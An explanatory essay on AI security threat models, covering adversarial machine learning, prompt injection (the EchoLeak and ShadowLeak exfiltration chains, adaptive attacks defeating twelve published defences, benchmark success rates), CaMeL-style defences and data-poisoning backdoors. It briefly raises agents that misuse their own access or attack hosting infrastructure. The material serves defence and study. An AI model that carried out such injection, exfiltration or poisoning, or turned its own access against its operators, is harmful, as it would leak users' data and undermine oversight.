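# Why AI systems need new threat models and security strategies

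## How cybersecurity models threats, and what it assumes about software

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who want to steal, alter or disable them. Its practitioners work from a threat model, which is a structured account of what they want to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what routes they could take. For about twenty years, researchers have argued that the assumptions behind threat models fit machine learning poorly. Their argument has become stronger since companies began to build products on large language models and let those products take actions.

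### The vocabulary of a threat model

Suppose a clinic lets patients book appointments through a website. The patient records are an asset. *Glossary of terminology* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2020), a handout for a course on software security, defines an asset as data, or the systems and applications that manage it, when they are the target of a potential threat. The adversary is whoever harms the protected system or plans to.

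The *attack surface* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Here, those points include the booking form, the staff login page and the server's link to its database. A trust boundary runs between the booking form and the server. Because any stranger can type into the form, the server must check data that crosses this boundary before relying on it. The course slides *Threat Modeling* define a trust boundary as the place where the level of trust changes for data or code. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises developers to find these places by drawing a system's main components, with arrows for the data that flows between them, and to mark the trust boundaries on the drawing.

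A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Kohnfelder and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a software bug that makes a successful attack possible. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves memory for, say, a hundred characters but receives five thousand. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where a skilled attacker can make the machine run it as code. The remedy is a patch, a correction to the program, in this case one that checks the input's length. According to NIST's *patch management* (2016) page, patches are usually the most effective answer to software flaws and often the only fully effective one.

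Security teams worldwide use shared systems to manage this cycle of finding and patching. The CVE programme keeps a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier, and CVSS provides a scoring system for severity. Researchers also have a shared procedure for reporting flaws to vendors before publishing them.

Since some flaws will always escape notice, designers also limit the damage they can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program receives no more access than its task requires. The clinic's booking server, for example, should be able to write appointments but not delete billing records.

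Practitioners classify harms by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, three aims that the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* defines in NIST's wording. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that those who need it can reach it in time. A stranger who reads a patient's file breaches confidentiality, one who alters a recorded dosage breaches integrity, and one who takes the records offline breaches availability.

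The *Threat Modeling* slides stress that threats exist even where no vulnerability does, can be accidental as well as malicious, and change whenever the system changes. A clinic that adds a chatbot to its website therefore has to revise its threat model, though people disagree about how much.

### How developers train a model, and what makes it an agent

A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program by hand. In machine learning the developer supplies examples and an algorithm searches for the rule. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, explain the procedure with an intrusion detection system, a program that sorts events on a network into normal traffic and intrusions. The developer collects a training set of past events xᵢ, each with its correct label yᵢ, and chooses a family F of candidate functions. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction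 lies from the correct label; a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training then means finding the function with the smallest total loss over the training set:

f* = argmin_(f ∈ F) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A small loss on past events is useful only if future events resemble them. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and an adversary has an incentive to violate it.

In a neural network, the members of F differ only in the values of a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The training algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly measures the loss on a batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No one chooses the individual weights, and the result usually contains no line that a programmer could read as a rule.

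A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further on examples of good responses so that it follows instructions. It produces its answers by predicting one token at a time. All of its input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any document the user wants summarised, reaches it as a sequence of tokens.

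An LLM by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a list of available tools, such as a web search, a database query and a command line. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence of tokens, and calls the model again, until the task ends. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of an agent that analyses network logs, detects an anomaly and starts a countermeasure with little or no human involvement. How much harm a wrong output can do depends on the tools and permissions in that loop. If the agent has access to a database, for example, a wrong output can delete a table.

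### Five assumptions

The argument that AI needs new threat models comes down to five assumptions of conventional security practice. These assumptions rarely appear in one list, and the argument seems to have no single founding text. People in different fields arrived at parts of it separately.

1. *A system can keep instructions apart from data.* The clinic's server treats the contents of a booking form as something to store, never as something to carry out. An LLM receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model processes, which researchers call prompt injection.
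2. *A flaw has a location, and a developer can patch it.* The buffer overflow sits in particular lines of code. A model's flaws arise from the interplay of training data and training algorithm, so that a repair may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all.
3. *The protected asset is distinct from the data that shaped it.* A thief who copies an ordinary program does not thereby obtain the records on which its programmers tested it. A trained model can retain traces of its training data that outsiders are able to extract, and anyone who alters the data beforehand alters the model.
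4. *Trusted components do not act on their own account.* An administrator who gives a database server access to patient records expects it to do what its code prescribes. An agent selects its own steps towards a goal, and can misuse legitimate access even when no attacker has compromised it.
5. *Attacks cost skilled human labour.* Defenders can leave some weaknesses for later because few people have the skill and time to exploit them. AI systems that find vulnerabilities and write convincing fraudulent messages make that labour cheaper.

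None of the five assumptions was ever wholly true. A buffer overflow can make a machine run data as instructions. Security teams have long planned for insiders who abuse their authorised access. As for labour, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points to phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there. It treats them as a sign that automation had put large-scale attacks within reach of unskilled people, well before LLMs could write a usable email. This is why some practitioners hold that nothing fundamental has changed.

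Still, some of these assumptions are built into the standard definitions. In the glossary by Kohnfelder and colleagues, an adversary is one or more individuals, an insider threat comes from a person who violates trust, and a vulnerability is a software bug. An AI agent that misuses its access because of something in its training fits none of these definitions well.

### From spam filters to a workshop report

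Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear classifier while leaving it readable to people. Such a filter in effect adds up a score for the words. Biggio and Roli recount this history partly to correct a common belief that adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, began in 2014. The field drew wide attention around that year because Szegedy and colleagues discovered that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. In one example, a network labels an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

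In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on machine learning systems along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, in which the adversary influences the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the adversary only probes the trained system. The second uses two of the classic aims of security, integrity and availability. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past an intrusion detector as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the detector becomes useless and the administrator may switch it off. The third axis runs from attacks that target one particular intrusion to attacks that can use any intrusion.

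Barreno and colleagues gave the example of a detector that keeps learning from live traffic. The new problem was that an adversary could shift the traffic gradually and so change what the detector accepts as normal, without touching its code. They discussed several defences, which they called speculative. They also described a trade-off that no patch removes, in which a learner that takes more from its data adapts better but is also easier for an adversary to steer.

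By 2017, Biggio and Roli had set out a full threat model for learning systems, organised by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goals include violating privacy, which completes the parallel with the three classic security aims. They write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. Defenders can test against the worst case by assuming the attacker knows all four. An attacker who knows only X and f can still collect similar data, train a substitute model, and then try the attacks that work on it against the real system.

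Biggio and Roli object to loosely describing attacks as made without any knowledge, because even an attacker who can only send queries knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker's capability depends on whether they have access to the training data or only to the inputs, and on practical constraints. Malware, for instance, must still work after being disguised.

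They wanted designers to simulate such attacks before deployment instead of waiting for real ones, as security engineers already did with other software. The early field therefore extended existing threat modelling. But its scope was narrow. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that this work treated models as small components inside larger systems, doing bounded jobs such as image recognition or fraud detection. An attacker could deceive such a component, but designers didn't have to consider what it might do with access to a command line.

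In July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether ordinary cybersecurity could accommodate these findings. Security practitioners, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials took part. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported the results the following April. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition covers more than software bugs, so a model can be vulnerable even if its code contains no mistake.

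Musser and colleagues identify four ways in which the flaws of AI systems differ from those of conventional software.

- The flaws depend on the particular training data, which makes them hard to predict before training is complete, and nobody can test the whole range of possible inputs.
- A patch may require retraining, which costs money and can make the model worse at its normal work; sometimes no patch is feasible.
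- Flaws can be short-lived or local. Where an organisation retrains a model continually, or adapts it separately on many devices, neither an attack nor its remedy may carry over from one version to the next.
- It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. A person who wears sunglasses makes facial recognition harder, and it would be odd to call every such person an attacker.

They infer from this that existing frameworks may need to be extended or adjusted. If known flaws can't be fully repaired, organisations will probably keep using the affected systems and focus on limiting the harm. The participants nevertheless saw too little difference to justify separate processes for AI. They judged the existing catalogue, scoring system and disclosure procedure broad enough for many AI flaws, if people who understand machine learning help to apply them. They warned organisations against giving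 this work to existing security teams without extra training.

This position is careful, but the evidence for it is thin, as Musser and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the known attacks came from research settings, and many experiments assumed an attacker who could alter individual pixels of an input image, which few real attackers can do. A majority of participants supported the recommendations, but individual authors do not necessarily endorse each one. The workshop met four months before the release of ChatGPT, and all four differences concern flaws in a model that an attacker exploits. They bear mainly on patching and on the link between a model and its data. They do not cover agents that misuse their own access or attackers who use AI.

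Intruders have traditionally sought higher privileges, access to other machines, or data to steal. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 2025 that an intruder who reaches an AI system may prefer to slow it down, flood its operators with false alarms or quietly reduce its accuracy. But they also say that, for someone who already has access, ordinary intrusion is often more practical than the mathematical attacks described in academic papers. Their survey therefore supports both expanding the threat model and continuing to secure servers, files and software libraries.

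### The 2026 agenda

*AI Security Priorities* is the broadest recent statement of the argument. Its authors come mainly from RAND, a research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gekker and colleagues name three developments since the early research. First, AI systems have become valuable targets, with weights that represent billions of dollars in research and development. Second, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Third, agents now have access to infrastructure, which combines the broad permissions of an insider with the scale of an outside attacker. Such agents don't fit well into older frameworks. Organisations are also adopting AI faster than they are preparing to secure it. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey cited in the paper, 66 percent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37 percent had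 a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment.

Gekker and colleagues conclude that AI security is "not simply an extension" of traditional cybersecurity, because it also involves strategy, policy and institutions. But they also say the field should build on existing frameworks and develop new capabilities only where risks specific to AI require them, which is closer to the workshop's position than the quoted phrase suggests. The main difference is that they want threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, a scenario absent from the four differences of 2023.

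More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda. The research team invited 30 people to scoping interviews, held five interviews, and used them to draw up a preliminary list of 60 projects. A workshop of 14 participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven further experts estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted the existing initiatives. The team calculated cost-effectiveness as average importance divided by the product of average effort and the number of existing initiatives plus one. This process produced 18 priority areas.

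The ranking deserves less weight than the list. Before averaging, the team converted the five importance scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so an average depends mostly on how many people gave the top score. With 14 raters, a single change from 4 to 5 moves a project's average by more than six points. The three highest projects (a national deterrence strategy, the sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies, and permission frameworks for agents) are within one point of each other. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, that the groups were small, and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample. The scores also neither support nor undermine the general thesis about the nature of AI security, because the experts ranked only the projects and the lead authors supplied the thesis as framing.

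Some of those authors have a financial interest in the subject, which they disclose at length. Three work for Irregular, which sells testing, evaluation and auditing services, and two of them founded the company and hold equity in it. The agenda recommends specifications for elite security testing, auditing protocols and wider standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that builds monitoring tools for agents, and the agenda calls for risk management and permission frameworks for agents. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors with these interests. The reviewers had no financial interest in organizations that the recommendations could affect. Still, a company that sells AI-specific security services gains when customers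 believe their existing security is not enough, which is close to the thesis.

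## Prompt injection: when instructions and data cannot be separated

Prompt injection breaks the first of the five assumptions, that a system can keep instructions separate from data. Programmers have dealt with a similar flaw in databases since the late 1990s, and they know how to fix it there.

### The cure for SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose the clinic's website lets patients look up an appointment by its booking code. A careless programmer builds the query as a line of text and pastes in whatever the visitor types. For a patient who types K7Q2, the database receives this:

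`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE code = 'K7Q2'`

A hostile visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x closes the code early, so the database engine reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor receives the clinic's whole appointment book.

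A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder, `WHERE code = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the query's structure before it handles the text, so it can only treat the text as a value to compare with stored codes. The hostile entry matches no appointment. This works against any entry, including those the programmer didn't anticipate.

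Now suppose the clinic uses an LLM to summarise referral letters. The developer can write a fixed instruction with a placeholder for the letter, but the model has to read the letter to summarise it, so the instruction and the letter end up in the same sequence of tokens. No parser determines beforehand which tokens are commands. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to ignore commands between them, but the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model more likely to respect them but does not guarantee that it will.

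The software developer Simon Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because of this comparison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls that the underlying mistake looked the same, since in both cases someone joins trusted and untrusted text into a single string.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning against taking the name "prompt injection" too literally. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) reports that many professionals with web security experience assume the two problems are conceptually alike, so they may expect a similar fix. A good defence against SQL injection enforces the distinction between instructions and data that the database engine already makes, but an LLM only predicts the next token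 and makes no such distinction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

David C proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority tricked it. For example, a clinic's web server may be allowed to open any patient file, and a stranger could send a request that makes it open one for them. A programmer can fix this server by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. An LLM can't make that check reliably, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

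Designers should therefore assume the attack will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve. If a model's output controls a tool, the designer should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to that tool. The most important safeguards are deterministic ones outside the model, which limit what the system can do regardless of what text the model reads. David C recommends a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A clinic would not let a stranger delete appointments, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to delete them either.

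Other measures only make a successful injection less likely. Marking untrusted text makes attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases achieve little, since an attacker can keep rewording a command. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. David C concludes that if the remaining risk is too high for a system, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

This argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that could separate the two kinds of text. But OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the opposite view, admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C bases his worry on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most of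 them had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to change the defaults. Companies are now adding LLMs to most of their applications in much the same way.

### From an email to a data leak

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, for example to get a discount from a customer service chatbot. A third party can also inject instructions indirectly, by planting them in material that the model will read for someone else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) mentions the distinction but treats both as one class of attack. The difference matters for a threat model because in an indirect attack the user is the victim and the attacker needs no account on the system.

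The best documented indirect attack on a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker has no access to Copilot and can only send an email to someone in the organisation.

1. The email reads like ordinary business correspondence and contains a request that is really meant for Copilot. Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect such attempts, and the phrasing gets past it.
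2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents and places them all in the same input.
3. Copilot follows the email's request and writes confidential details into a web address within its answer. A filter normally removes external links from answers, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
4. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click.
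5. The browser is supposed to refuse images from unapproved sites. The address leads through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which forwards the request, and with it the confidential details, to the attacker's server.

The employee sees at most a broken image. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

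Existing processes for handling vulnerabilities could accommodate the flaw, much as the 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning had expected. Its identifier is CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, though researchers took data only in a controlled demonstration. Steps 3 to 5 exploit conventional flaws that Microsoft could fix individually: an incomplete filter, automatic image loading and an overly trusted service. Steps 1 and 2 can't be fixed the same way, because Copilot is meant to read outsiders' emails alongside internal documents.

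ShadowLeak, a related attack from the same year, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in accounts connected to Gmail. Here too a crafted email carried hidden instructions, but the agent sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, so conventional monitoring of the user's browser or company network might miss the request. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August 2025, and again there is no sign of real victims.

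Reddy and Gujral believe that a hard separation between instructions and external text in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, wrapping external text in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. By the time they published this proposal, other researchers were testing a similar method.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test defences against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that a real attacker studies the defence and adjusts. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. Their automated attacks proposed candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores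 to improve the next round. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The rest address prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the prompt that marks text or repeats the task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
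| Optimised wording in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Further training on examples of attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker does not know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
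| A hidden test that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting, in the first row, marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted from untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral's tags work on the same principle, so they would probably have stopped the original EchoLeak email but failed against a sender who knew about them.

The percentages overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and in the detector tests they gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone sending a malicious email would not see. The benchmarks also differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The human results are harder to discount. The participants had limited information, yet collectively they succeeded in every scenario in a subset that the automated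 search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they are cheap to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Success rates in 2026

Models have become considerably more resistant since then. In July 2026, Anthropic published figures in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 5. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It includes 28 scenarios in which the attacker aims to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money, and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models in a public competition. The benchmark measures the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

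That probability was 0.2 percent for one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0 percent for fifteen. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 percent, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol they were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, at 16.5 percent for fifteen attempts. Government institutes helped to build the benchmark, but Anthropic ran these tests itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, a practice that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

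Anthropic ran adaptive tests of its own models. The following table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
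| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Only 0.56 percent of individual coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but 200 attempts per scenario were enough to break a third of the scenarios. Anthropic notes that its test favours the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. The coding test also favours the model in one respect, because Gray Swan's attacking program had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones.

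The zero in the last cell prompted The Decoder's headline. Anthropic got this result with safeguards it calls auto mode, which inspect incoming text for injections and separately block dangerous actions. Zero is a strong result for ten attempts, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a true failure rate of about 2 percent could still have produced it. Both safeguards are detectors, and Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, including several in combination. Anthropic was still preparing a live competition in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

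Earlier reports of zero successful attacks have not held up well. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card of February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. Five months later, as the table shows, attacks in coding environments succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The two results are hard to compare because the tests may have differed in both their scenarios and the attacker's skill. Results for Opus 4.6 also varied widely by setting. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

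A model that resists every attack in one test can still fail in another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports an independent test of five models against 949 attack cases each. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defence, but on the Gray Swan benchmark, 20.8 percent of attackers succeeded against it within fifteen attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect result may reflect the attacks they used more than the strength of the model.

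The trend towards more resistant models is nevertheless real. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that the model had a failure rate of 33.6 percent within ten attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark, while some competitors reached 92 percent. Switching to a more resistant model makes successful attacks less likely, but it does not limit what happens when one succeeds.

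### Taking the decision away from the model

The software around the model has to impose such a limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, each of which limits what the agent can do.

In the most restrictive design, the model only translates a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the result. Such a customer service bot could send a patient a link to their last invoice but do little else. A looser design lets the model write a fixed list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. An agent asked to send today's schedule to a manager would commit to reading the calendar and then sending one email to that manager. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient,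 but it can still alter what the email says.

Other designs divide the work among several models. An agent collecting invoices from a folder can have a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for one. A system can also defend against direct injection by deleting the user's request from the model's input after the model has turned it into a database query and before the model writes its reply.

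*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced a more general division. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model returns its findings under a label, such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then tell ordinary software to display or send the labelled findings without seeing them itself.

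In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, pointed out a gap in this arrangement and built a system, CaMeL, to close it. Willison explains how it works. Suppose a clinic employee asks an agent to find a patient's new email address in the latest message and send her a reminder about tomorrow's appointment.

1. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python with three lines, which fetch the latest message, have the quarantined model extract an email address from it, and send the reminder to that address.
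2. An interpreter, which is conventional software with no AI in it, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and stores it as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, which record where it came from and who may read it. The address came out of the message, so it inherits the message's status as untrusted.
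5. Before any tool runs, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. The policy here allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the address is not on the clinic's list, the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

An attacker who wrote the message can make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. The older pattern had no defense against this and would have sent the email. In CaMeL, tags record where the address came from, and the policy uses them to stop the email.

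Peters-Gill and colleagues define an agent as having control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL guarantees this property and also enforces a policy on every tool call. The guarantee holds even if an attacker fools the quarantined model completely, but it depends on a correct interpreter, a suitable policy and a user request that contains nothing hostile. A user who pastes text from a website into the request can't be sure it meets the last condition.

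Willison welcomes CaMeL because it relies on control-flow integrity and data tagging, both established ideas in computer security, whereas most other proposals add more AI. This supports the practitioners who see nothing fundamentally new, since the most dependable remedy so far for this LLM weakness comes from traditional security. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the twelve defences they tested. Five of these researchers had helped write the CaMeL paper, so the results, though they appear sound, also support an approach in which those five have a stake.

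### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL substantially reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, though estimates of the reduction vary. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also proposes a competing system, attributes many such failures to programs that run correctly but end before the task is finished. For instance, the agent retrieves the right document but returns it without answering the question. How often this happens depends on how reliably the underlying model writes the programs CaMeL needs.

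Stronger models should therefore lose less performance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that they do. They tested systems of several cooperating agents on 112 professional tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with the older GPT-4o.

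CaMeL's policies account for part of its protection and part of its loss in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Someone also has to write these policies and keep them current. If a policy is too strict, the system keeps asking for permission, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that tired users may start approving everything. An attacker who can't get past the interpreter may then succeed because a user approves the action.

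Policies are hardest to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a click, unlike a command to send an email, can do anything from logging a user in to deleting a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents without policies. Since the planning model never sees the screen, it has to anticipate every situation in advance, and its plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. They remained vulnerable to an attack called branch steering, in which a misleading image or button, such as an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, causes the agent to choose a harmful branch of its own plan. Checking the screen against the page's code or a second model's reading gave only partial protection.

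Defenses can also fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent never obeyed the planted instruction, but it pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

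The repair is close to a parameterised query. An agent's request to another agent is now split into an instruction that must not contain anything from a tool's output and a separate set of values that the receiving planner can't read. In the tests, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the split requests. The repair lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

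An agent cannot keep instructions separate from data when the user wants it to take instructions from the data. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. In the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* without policy checks, the planning model solved this task by writing a loop that carried out whatever the file requested, which gave control to the file's author. Debenedetti and colleagues place a case of this kind outside their threat model. Such tasks are common, though. For example, an assistant that handles a clinic's incoming mail is useful because it does what the letters ask. The clinic can restrict that assistant to actions it would let any correspondent trigger, such as requesting an appointment, and leave the rest of the mail to its staff.

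## Attacks through training data and components, and theft of the model

Prompt injection targets a model already in use. An attacker can also act months earlier, through the training data or components a developer uses to build the model, or can copy the model without changing it. These attacks are relevant to the second and third of the five assumptions, that a developer can find and patch a flaw and that an asset is distinct from the data that shaped it.

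### How poisoned data becomes a backdoor

Suppose the clinic trains a model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. It uses several thousand old letters, each with the label a doctor gave it. Someone with access to the archive adds a few letters that describe urgent cases, contain an unusual phrase t, and carry the label "routine". This is data poisoning. Training now searches for the function with the smallest total loss over both groups:

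f* = argmin_(f ∈ F) [ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(xⱼ + t), "routine") ]

The first sum covers the genuine letters and the second the poisoned ones. Since no genuine letter contains the phrase t, one function can make both sums small by sorting letters correctly when t is absent and outputting "routine" when it is present. In a neural network, every batch with a poisoned letter shifts the weights slightly towards this extra rule, and the genuine letters do little to reverse the shift. The finished model has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

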